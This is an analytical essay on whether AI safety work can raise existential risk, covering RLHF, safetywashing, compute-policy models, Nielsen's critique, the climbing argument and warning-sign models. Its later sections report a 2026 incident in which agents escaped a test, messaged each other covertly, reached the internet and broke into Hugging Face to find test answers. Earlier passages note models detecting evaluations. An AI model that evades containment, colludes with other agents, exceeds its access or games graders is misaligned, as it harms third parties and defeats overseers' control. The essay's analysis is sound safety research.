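Deflectors might cause the same kind of disaster that they are meant to prevent, so the risk they add and the risk they remove can both be measured in impacts per century. A policy that reduces risk from nanotechnology but increases risk from AI is harder to assess, because someone has to decide how much of one risk to accept in exchange for less of the other.

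Researchers can also measure the natural risk. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) simulated 5 million near-Earth objects, of which three hit the Earth, and estimated that an object more than 140 metres wide hits about once in 11,000 years. Nesvorný and colleagues put the interval at about 20,000 years. The two estimates differ by about a factor of two, which is modest for a risk of this kind, and the 2025 paper finds that recent estimates broadly resemble one that the astronomer Ernst Öpik made in 1958.

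The most important distinction is between finding asteroids and moving them. Telescopes can't move asteroids, so the world could remove most of the known risk without building anything that could cause an impact. A catalogue of asteroids would still help an attacker choose one, but it also helps everyone else notice when an asteroid has left its predicted path. Someone who wanted to raise existential risk would gain more from accurate steering than from a public catalogue. Alignment research is harder to divide this way, because the same result can make an AI system both safer and more capable.

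## Alignment research that also makes AI more capable

Safety researchers, many of them at OpenAI, spent years developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. Companies then used it to turn language models into popular products. People who worry about existential risk disagree about whether developing RLHF did more to reduce the risk or to raise it.

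### Training a model on people's preferences

It is hard to write down what makes an answer helpful or honest, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF relies on this. A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text, which may respond to a question with a good answer or with five more questions, since both occur on the internet. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people compare them. A separate reward model learns from the comparisons to give each answer a score. In the standard version, it predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

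1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score)),

so an answer that scores one point more than its rival should win about 73% of the time. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the original model until its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. People only have to judge a small fraction of the answers, because the reward model scores the rest.

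Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that human judges like, which may not be safe. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) reports that OpenAI first used the method to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible, and only later to make it harmless. When a tester of the helpful version posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named some. A model can also learn to give answers that only look good to the judges.

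In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) writes that he expected difficulties of this kind when he worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He wanted to build the simple version first and then improve on it. More ambitious proposals include having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and giving people AI assistants to help evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. These methods also train AI on expensive human judgements, which most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought was impractical. He also thought it would be hard to interest anyone in the eventual failures of a method nobody had built.

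### What ChatGPT owed to safety research

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Google's parent company reportedly declared a "code red" and turned its attention to AI products.

Christiano published his defence of RLHF soon afterwards. He made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He didn't think RLHF had mattered much commercially, because a model that just imitates examples of good answers does nearly as well.

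His main critic in the comments thought that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, with an effect equal to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success. The critic also doubted that anyone else had been about to develop the method, because only OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI, had done so between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic put that gap at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which makes the point stronger.

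Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was built for conversation and much easier to try than earlier models, at a time when few had noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less than they seemed to, though all of their figures are guesses. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%, and Christiano accepted that. He estimated that OpenAI could have delayed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by one to four weeks if it had never released ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money would go disproportionately to the most ambitious projects. The critic also credited RLHF with at least half of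 ChatGPT's effect, or at least four to eight weeks.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for its aggressive replies in February 2023. Relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, the critic concluded that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough for a commercial product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it kept repeating itself and earlier models without RLHF did not. This evidence is inconclusive because it comes from one chatbot whose training history is uncertain.

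Both sides argued at length about whether RLHF was inevitable, but settling that wouldn't settle whether the work was good. If other people would have developed the method two years later, OpenAI's researchers brought both its benefits and its harms forward by two years. A commenter argued to Christiano that if RLHF was going to happen anyway, his work was neutral, and if it wasn't, the work did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and differently does matter, and that people have to weigh a harm against the benefits before calling the result negative. He is right, but he still needs a reason to think the work brought the benefits forward by more than the harms.

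OpenAI's researchers began working on RLHF before it had much commercial value, and Christiano thinks companies would have developed it once it did. If so, the work probably sped up the industry by only weeks, and it gave safety researchers years of experience. But the benefit was smaller than he had hoped, because he had expected methods like debate to start working on the mid-sized models of the time and was wrong about the size needed by about two orders of magnitude. He concedes that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches better suited to small models, and he finds this the most compelling argument against the value of the work.

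Christiano also objects to slowing AI down by leaving it less useful. He compares this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. He expects much of the delay would be lost later, when people discovered how capable the systems already were and rushed to catch up.

### Capabilities externalities

A capabilities externality is an increase in a system's general ability that comes as a side effect of safety work. The term comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which illustrates it with a researcher trying to raise a model's score on a safety measure. If the score rises and the model's general ability stays the same, the model is probably safer. If both rise, the score alone can't show whether the model is more or less dangerous, because a more able system makes fewer mistakes but can do more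 damage, whether someone misuses it or it acts on its own.

They expect such side effects when researchers train models on people's preferences about everyday tasks, since users prefer smarter models. Truthfulness is another doubtful goal. A model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by judging more accurately how sure it should be, or by saying what it believes. Knowing more facts makes a model more capable, so they suggest that safety researchers work on the other two.

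Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety research should improve the balance between safety and capability. Some researchers reply that they need more capable models before they can study the most serious problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that the rest of the field will build these models without safety researchers' help. Christiano's experience supports this answer, since his more ambitious methods had to wait for larger models, which companies had strong reasons to build.

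### Safety tests that measure ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety scores follow general ability. The researchers gave each of 26 chat models an ability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score is the weighted combination of test results that best separates the models, and it captured about 71% of the variation between them. The researchers then ranked the models by ability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

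| Test (higher scores mean safer) | What it measures | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting people's attempts to get around safeguards | −31% |
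| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety test that correlates with ability at 80% is hard to tell apart from an ability test. About half of the safety tests correlated closely with ability. A company could improve its results on these tests by training a larger model and then advertise the gain as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

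A metric's formula can hide the problem. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose one model always assigns 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always assigns 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the less accurate model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the more accurate one. In the study, rankings by Brier score agreed with rankings by accuracy at 95.5%, compared with only 20% for a measure that isolates calibration error.

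An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. A more capable model may well repeat fewer misconceptions, but that problem is likely to shrink without help from safety researchers. A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, since random scores would also tend to have a correlation near zero. With only 26 models, several from the same companies, a correlation between about −39% and 39% could easily be due to chance. The study also compared models rather than techniques, so it can't show whether RLHF or any other method improves safety more than ability.

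These figures also come only from models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3, which are far less capable than current ones. Ren and colleagues suspect that one of their tests of resistance to trick questions measured something distinct from ability in earlier models, although by 2024 it mostly followed ability. They found that tests of behaviour were often less tied to ability than tests of knowledge. Anthropic's blackmail scenario tests behaviour, but newer models often detect when they are being tested. A model may then behave well because it is capable enough to detect the test, which would tie its score to ability again.

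### When cheaper computing makes developers safer

Whether a capabilities externality outweighs a safety gain depends on how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of this. Developers compete to win a market, and each buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

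performance = *B* × (computing for performance)^*β*

safety = *A* × (computing for safety)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* are the productivity of each kind of work, and *α* and *β* set how quickly extra computing increases output. The larger *θ* is, the more each gain in performance reduces safety.

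When the developers are identical, more expensive computing makes the world safer only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Otherwise, cheaper computing is safer. Jensen and colleagues checked this by computer for many combinations of values but didn't prove it in general.

For example, suppose that *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and that two developers each start with a safety of 9. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Computing then becomes cheaper, and both developers double the amount they use for performance and for safety. This multiplies each developer's safety by 2^(*α* − *θβ*).

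| | *θ* = 0.5 | *θ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is multiplied by | 1.19 | 0.71 |
| Each developer's new safety | 10.7 | 6.4 |
| Chance of a disaster | 16.4% | 25.3% |

The formula can also be used to judge a research result, though Jensen and colleagues do not use it this way. Suppose a discovery makes safety work 30% more productive and performance work 20% more productive, while spending stays the same. Safety then changes by a factor of 1.3 ÷ 1.2^*θ*, which is 1.19 when *θ* is 0.5 and 0.90 when *θ* is 2. Although the discovery improves safety work more than performance work, it makes the world safer only if *θ* is below about 1.4. Nobody has measured *θ* for the systems that might cause an existential catastrophe. Alignment research that lowers *θ* would make every later advance in computing less dangerous.

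The model also has a surprising implication about which developer to support. Suppose one developer thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as its rival thinks, and a government can halve the price of computing for one of them. In one worked example, the world is safer at every value of *θ* shown if the government subsidises the less worried developer. Subsidising the more worried developer puts its rival under pressure to cut corners on safety, and the more worried developer may be unable to make up for that. If the less worried developer gets the subsidy, it has less need to cut corners, and the more worried one won't cut many in response.

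This doesn't always hold. Under other assumptions about productivity, helping the careful developer is better when *θ* is high. A big enough subsidy to either developer also makes the world very safe, because its rival can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can spend freely on safety. This result assumes that developers care only about winning, not about how powerful the winning system is. Someone who wanted more risk might give a careful company moderate help, enough to alarm its rivals but not enough to stop them from competing.

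### Nielsen's case against alignment as a goal

Everything so far assumes that a well-aligned AI system is safer than a badly aligned one of equal ability. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in 2025 that this is the wrong thing to focus on, and restated much of the argument in *Which Future?* (2026). He thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligent AI would give to whoever or whatever directs it. Such an AI could discover destructive technologies far faster than people can develop defences. Deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and underpinned nuclear weapons.

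Alignment doesn't remove this danger, because an obedient system will also obey people who want to do harm. Safeguards are often easy to remove from a model. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly available language model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Armies and some companies will also have reasons to build models without safeguards.

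Alignment makes AI easier to sell. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) classes RLHF as the kind of safety that markets supply on their own. For example, when three of the first commercial jets crashed within a year, airlines stopped buying them and other manufacturers learned to build safer ones. Users also quickly notice a rude or useless chatbot. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow or falls on everyone, as with the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Nielsen concludes that alignment researchers are helping to bring dangerous power into the world sooner, while protections that nobody can sell remain neglected.

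Nielsen would put more effort into making the rest of the world safe. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, on things like materials, building codes and detection. Nielsen points out that people don't deal with fire by putting guardrails on matches. Safety matches are a partial exception, since they light only on a specially prepared surface, but most of the protection does come from elsewhere.

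The best reply is that an AI, unlike a fire, can plan. Nielsen agrees that people could lose control of a superintelligent AI, and an AI trying to defeat the defences could look for gaps in them. It might not need new weapons if people had already put it in charge of factories and power grids. Defences that can keep up with AI will probably have to use AI too, so somebody has to make sure it does what the defenders intend. Misuse is a reason to control who gets the most powerful models, but that does little good if the models don't obey anyone.

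Nielsen's argument is much stronger if nearly all the danger comes from people misusing AI rather than from loss of control. In the earlier example of a safety measure that backfires, the system had a 0.5 chance of being built and a 0.10 chance of causing a catastrophe if built, for a total risk of 5%. Suppose loss of control accounts for 0.06 of that 0.10 and misuse for 0.04. Alignment research that halves the danger from loss of control reduces the 0.10 to 0.07, so it raises the total risk only if it pushes the chance of building the system above 0.05 ÷ 0.07, or about 0.71. If loss of control accounts for only 0.01 and misuse for 0.09, the same research reduces the 0.10 only to 0.095, and the total risk rises once the chance of building the system exceeds about 0.53.

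If someone will build the system anyway, alignment research can do harm only by making it arrive earlier or by making it more useful to bad people. A difference of a few weeks, as in the dispute over RLHF, would barely reduce the time governments have to prepare. Nielsen could answer that alignment research as a whole has a much larger effect than one technique. But if markets already supply this kind of safety, companies would have done most of the work themselves, and safety researchers can't have sped up AI progress by much. This weakens the accusation but supports his advice to work on what markets neglect.

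### Telling helpful research from harmful

Someone who wanted more existential risk would fund the parts of alignment research that customers want and call them safety work. They would have little reason to oppose alignment research in general. Ren and colleagues describe how research gets the safety label without any such plan, because a well-known safety team did it, a company wants to look responsible, or the applicants know what the grant-maker is looking for.

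A funder can ask whether a company with no interest in preventing catastrophes would still pay for the work. Guest and colleagues advise governments and charities to favour research that reduces large-scale risk the most relative to how much it increases usefulness, because companies already have a strong incentive to make their products useful. Their suggestions include research on systems that avoid gaining more power than they need, on detecting unusual behaviour, and on small, deliberately misaligned models. They acknowledge that some of their reviewers disagreed with the list. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that the more closely a deliberately misaligned model resembles a future dangerous system, the more likely building it is to advance AI in general.

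Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to report how much a method improves both a safety score and ordinary performance. Testing the same underlying model with and without the method makes the comparison fairer. Ren and colleagues doubt that people will follow such rules once a test becomes popular, so they prefer tests designed to have a low correlation with ordinary performance, like the measure that isolates calibration error. They also recommend working on problems that will remain or get worse as models improve. Sycophancy was one of these in 2024, whereas common misconceptions were becoming rarer in newer models without special effort.

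Good scores still don't show what a developer will do with a safer model. Guest and colleagues warn of a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for a company to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a system would earn a company $1 billion and bring society $10 billion in benefits. A disaster would cost the company all $10 billion it has and cost society $1 trillion. The company will release the system if the chance of disaster is below 10%, but society gains only if the chance is below 1%. Research that reduces the chance from 20% to 5% therefore leads to a release that costs society $40 billion on average. If the research reduces it to 0.5%, society gains $5 billion on average.

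In this example the research is harmful only because the company decides alone. If a regulator could block the release at 5%, the same research would be progress towards 1%. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend licences for risky releases, outside audits to prevent a false sense of security, and the power to withdraw a system if serious problems appear. To keep aligned AI from serving malicious people, they suggest limits on publishing the most powerful models and on who can use large amounts of computing power.

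Researchers can also choose whom to share their results with. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, may help catch an AI that deceives people, but it has also helped researchers design a model that handles longer texts. Sharing such results only with people who work on safeguards would reduce this side effect, but other scientists couldn't check the results or build on them. Guest and colleagues think this will often make secrecy a bad choice.

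The answers for the same research can change over time. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought this kind of training was impractical, so a charity that funded it then would have been supporting neglected work. By early 2023 it was improving a product with 100 million users, and further work to make chatbots more pleasant no longer needed a charity's money.

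## The argument that preventing small AI failures makes the first large one worse

A safety measure can also raise existential risk because it works. If it prevents AI failures today, companies keep building, and AI may be much more powerful when it does fail. *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) turns this worry into an argument that safety measures are dangerous in themselves. It presents the argument as a puzzle, because the premises seem reasonable but the conclusion seems absurd. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

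### Chalk for a doomed climber

The argument begins with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground when she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk, she would climb higher before falling. She might break a few bones if she fell from four feet, but a fall from much higher would kill her, so you should refuse.

The argument about AI has the same structure:

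1. A safety failure is certain to happen. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we take safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't take safety measures. The second and third premises are about expectations, so a few exceptions don't refute them. The climber might fall a long way onto a pillow or a short way onto a spike, but long falls are still worse on average.

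Cappelen and colleagues don't object to safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't make it more dangerous later, and locking your door doesn't make burglars stronger. Aircraft maintenance checklists are closer to the AI case, since they may have contributed to larger planes, whose crashes kill more people, but hardly anyone thinks the crashes outweigh the benefits of air travel. Cappelen and colleagues expect the potential harm from AI, however, to keep growing, possibly without limit.

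According to a footnote, the argument might have a limit. Once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher doesn't make the fall any worse. Likewise, if extinction is the worst that AI can do, the argument applies only while AI failures are survivable. After that, postponing a failure doesn't make it any worse.

### When failure is less than certain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first failure would kill 20,000 people if it came soon, and that a safety measure would postpone it until AI was powerful enough to kill 2 million. If the failure is certain either way, the measure causes 1.98 million more deaths. But if the measure might prevent the failure altogether, it saves lives on average as long as the chance of the later failure is below 1%, because 1% of 2 million is 20,000.

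In general, a measure that multiplies the harm of a failure by *g* and its probability by *r* does good if

*g* × *r* < 1.

In the example *g* is 100, which makes the test very hard to pass. A measure that only postpones the failure until it would kill 30,000 people has a *g* of 1.5, and needs to cut the probability by more than a third. If failure is certain whatever anybody does, *r* is always 1, and the measure fails the test if the harm grows at all. Doubting that failure is certain isn't enough to defeat the argument, because the measure still has to cut the probability by a larger factor than the delay increases the harm.

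Cappelen and colleagues use "optimism" to mean the hope that safety can improve faster than danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt it. The first is bottlenecking: every safeguard depends somewhere on a fallible programmer, regulator or off switch, and there is a limit to how reliable these can be. The second is the perfection barrier. As safety nears perfection, each further improvement is harder than the last, much as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, while causing damage takes no precision. The third is equilibrium fluctuation. Even if AI helps people improve safeguards as fast as the dangers grow, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a single period when danger is ahead could end in disaster.

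These reasons are more convincing the further ahead one looks. A constant 1% annual chance of failure adds up to 63% over a century and more than 99% over five centuries. If the chance is 1% in the first year and halves each year, the total never reaches 2%. Bottlenecking is a reason to think the chance can't keep halving. But if it stopped falling at 0.1% a year, failure would take about 700 years to become more likely than not, and people might decide to stop making AI more powerful in the meantime. The premise that failure is certain is therefore reasonable over very long periods if people keep making AI more powerful, but much less reasonable for the next few decades.

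### Handles and nets

A second reply is to mitigate failures, making them less harmful instead of less likely. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation faces the same bottlenecks, and that undoing harm is even harder than preventing it. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing in a stone, but flattening them would take extraordinary precision. Mitigation may also delay some failures or make their timing less predictable. Cappelen and colleagues think it would add more harm through late failures than it would prevent in early ones.

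They make one large concession, though. Handles fixed to the rock would let the climber get higher, but she could also grab one as she fell, so the handles "could be a great idea". Many real safety measures seem more like handles than like chalk. For example, a system that detects an AI misbehaving and shuts it down will prevent some failures and cut others short.

### A fall that doesn't end the climb

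Someone might also accept that safety measures make the first failure worse, but argue that we should count all the failures and benefits, not just that one. Cappelen and colleagues call this holism. To the version in which AI does enough good to be worth a final disaster, they reply that nobody can predict the benefits confidently enough to take that risk.

They illustrate another version with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. It would be absurd to let the village die to keep the first attack small.

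They reply that we can't be so sure of later AI disasters. The destruction of the village might frighten the town into protecting itself. Or AI that seems safe may attract more funding, bringing the final disaster sooner. Both replies are reasonable, but they concern how people act after a first failure or without one, which the four premises don't cover.

The comparison with a climber can mislead here, because a fall puts her back on the ground. After an AI failure, the company may switch off the system that failed, but its other systems and its rivals' remain as powerful as before, and people still know how to build them. An early failure therefore reduces the total harm only if it changes what people do next. In the earlier example, suppose the failure that kills 2 million is otherwise certain. Allowing the one that kills 20,000 would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of the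 larger one by more than 1 percentage point.

Cappelen and colleagues do discuss learning from failure, but as an argument for safety measures, because people would learn more from the worse failure that comes later. They reply that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. Their reply again assumes that every climb starts from the ground.

### Accidents that lead to a ban

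*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years. Scientists might never manage to build extremely powerful systems, or humanity might ban them. If such systems exist, their goals might give them no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each way has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Raising the chance of a ban to 60% would lower that to 5%.

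A ban faces three obstacles. People disagree about whether AI is an existential threat, governments and companies want its benefits, and nobody wants to stop while rivals carry on. An accident could help with at least two, by convincing people of the danger and by giving every government the same obvious thing to prohibit. In the paper's example, an AI in 2030 could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed and development continues. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

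This argument doesn't depend on failure being certain, and an example with invented numbers shows what it does depend on. Suppose that a city-sized accident has a 50% chance of happening, that a safety measure cuts this to 10%, and that any ban is permanent and removes all later danger. Without a ban, AI has a 10% chance of later causing an existential catastrophe. If an accident leads to a ban with probability *b*, the existential risk is (1 − 0.5*b*) × 10% without the measure and (1 − 0.1*b*) × 10% with it.

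| Chance that an accident leads to a ban | Risk without the measure | Risk with the measure | Cut in the later danger that would make up the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.95% | 9.99% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 8% |
| 80% | 6.0% | 9.2% | 35% |

The third column applies if the measure is useless against the stronger system, as in the paper's scenario. If work on the measure also makes later systems safer by the proportion in the last column, the measure does no harm overall. That proportion is small unless accidents are very likely to produce bans.

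According to *AI Survival Stories*, an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if it doesn't look like a small change to the system would have prevented it. Large accidents are less likely to happen than small ones, however. The paper's account is in some tension with the climbing argument, although two of the philosophers worked on both. If safety measures make the first failure bigger, they might also make it more likely to lead to a ban.

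History offers some support for the idea that accidents end technologies. The paper's examples are the *Hindenburg* disaster, which ended the use of airships, and the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, which injured no one but after which nobody has built an American nuclear power plant from scratch. But air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and neither cars nor polluting devices have been banned. The number of deaths evidently doesn't determine whether a technology is banned. And no ban that followed an accident has yet lasted close to a thousand years.

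### The attack on Hugging Face

A warning sign is a visible but survivable AI failure that could lead companies or governments to act. The clearest example so far is the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. It killed nobody, so it falls far short of a failure in the climbing argument's sense, but it shows how people respond.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main account. During training in May and June, agents that should have been working separately found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service and to reach the internet through it. Early in July their activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed testing.

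The agents soon re-established contact. They were taking a test of hacking ability in which 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model. Some agents looked for the solutions elsewhere, and over several days they broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Some agents read the messages and refused to take part. Most of the others already had the answers they needed, but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found them. The attack didn't improve their scores.

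OpenAI already had measures that would probably have prevented this attack. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. In a later test, the instructions and software that come with the public version of ChatGPT made a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had used these measures in July, the public would probably have had no attack to learn from.

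OpenAI could still have learned from an alert. But one of its teams had already noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, and the people who dealt with the crash in July didn't know how significant this was. The company changed course only in response to an attack on another company.

### What companies and governments did next

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and announced stricter controls that would slow its research somewhat. It later shut down and locked away the research model chiefly responsible. In August, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, it disclosed that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks, its first pause for safety reasons. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold. The new safeguards add about 20%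 to the computing needed for some kinds of training. Staff who receive a serious alert must stop the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

It is hard to tell how much of this the attack caused. Forlini reports that OpenAI described the safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening them in response to the attack and, separately, to the abilities of Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated Astra's cybersecurity risk as critical, and its written policy required it to pause at that level. So OpenAI might have paused that summer even if its agents had never left the test.

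Proposals came quickly in Washington. On 23 July members of the House unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan plan that cites the attack and would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security. OpenAI had admitted its part in the attack only two days before the House bill appeared, so the bill's sponsors had probably been working on it already. A month later Representative Suhas Subramanyam was trying to add rules about containing models to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. In September, senators of both parties demanded information from OpenAI, according to ABC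 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. By the end of the month bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that one bipartisan bill under negotiation was motivated mainly by the resignation of a researcher at Anthropic rather than by the attack.

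The attack was never likely to lead to a ban by the standards of *AI Survival Stories*. AI had clearly caused it, but it hurt nobody, and OpenAI could plausibly promise to prevent a repeat by extending safeguards it already used elsewhere. The attack is therefore weak evidence about what a disaster that killed thousands would lead to.

### Safety effort as a thermostat

In one model of how people respond to warning signs, these signs make companies and governments more aware of the danger, so they put more effort into safety. Failures then become rarer, awareness fades, and so does the effort. If a charity adds some effort of its own, companies and governments reduce theirs. The model's analogy is a thermostat, which turns the heating down when someone lights a fire in the room.

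In the model, companies also have a commercial reason to spend on safety, because failures damage their brands and invite lawsuits and regulation. They spend until another dollar would earn more if it went into making AI more capable. A charity that pays for safety work a company would have done anyway achieves roughly nothing, and frees some of the company's money for building more capable AI. Even if the charity gets companies to do useful safety work they would otherwise have skipped, that work prevents some warning signs, so awareness falls and effort elsewhere may fall with it.

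A little algebra shows when this matters. Let the amount of visible trouble be 100 minus the total safety effort, and suppose that companies and governments supply *g* units of effort for every unit of trouble they see. If charities supply *F* units, total effort settles at

(*F* + 100*g*) ÷ (1 + *g*).

With *g* at 4 and no charities, total effort is 80. If charities then add 10 units, the others cut their effort from 80 to 72, and the total rises only to 82. With *g* at 0.25, total effort without charities is 20, and the same 10 units raise it to 28. The more strongly people react to what they see, the less charitable work adds to the total. OpenAI's response suggests a high *g* for companies, though Astra makes this less clear. The response in Congress suggests a low one.

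The balance depends on visible failures, so effort can settle far too low. An AI that behaves well only because it expects to be watched produces no warning signs. The model is therefore a reason to prefer work that changes how people will handle later systems without much affecting the number of failures they see now, such as ambitious long-term alignment research, ways to check that countries are keeping a treaty, and political advocacy. The model no longer applies once AI can take over the world, because a safety failure would then be the catastrophe itself.

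The argument's weakest assumption is that effort fades when the warnings stop. Sometimes it does, but rules and institutions often outlast the alarm that produced them. American aviation set up a system for reporting near misses after the 1974 crash near Dulles airport, and it is still running. If AI safety improvements last in the same way, a charity that pays for one now does more good than the argument implies.

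### Letting an accident happen

Nobody can choose the size of an accident, which is a reason not to cut back safety work in the hope of getting more warning signs. The accident would have to be big enough to alarm people and small enough to survive. OpenAI's security team didn't catch the agents until 19 July, about a week after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. By then the agents had also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. More capable agents with the same head start could have done much more.

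People may also learn the wrong lesson from a failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first understood the attack mainly as a security problem, and only later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A government that stopped at the first explanation would have required better security and done nothing about the models' behaviour. A strong reaction can also do harm. After Three Mile Island, coal and gas supplied some of the electricity that new nuclear plants might have produced, and burning these fuels adds to the air pollution that kills millions of people a year. A legislature that had just seen AI destroy part of a city would probably pass a law, but that law might do little about the cause or make matters worse.

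Withholding chalk from a climber is meant to protect her, and she chose to climb, but the victims of an AI accident would be harmed so that everyone else could learn from it, and most of them would have had no say in building the system. Someone who withholds a working safeguard so that people will die shares the blame for their deaths, unlike someone who failed to invent one.

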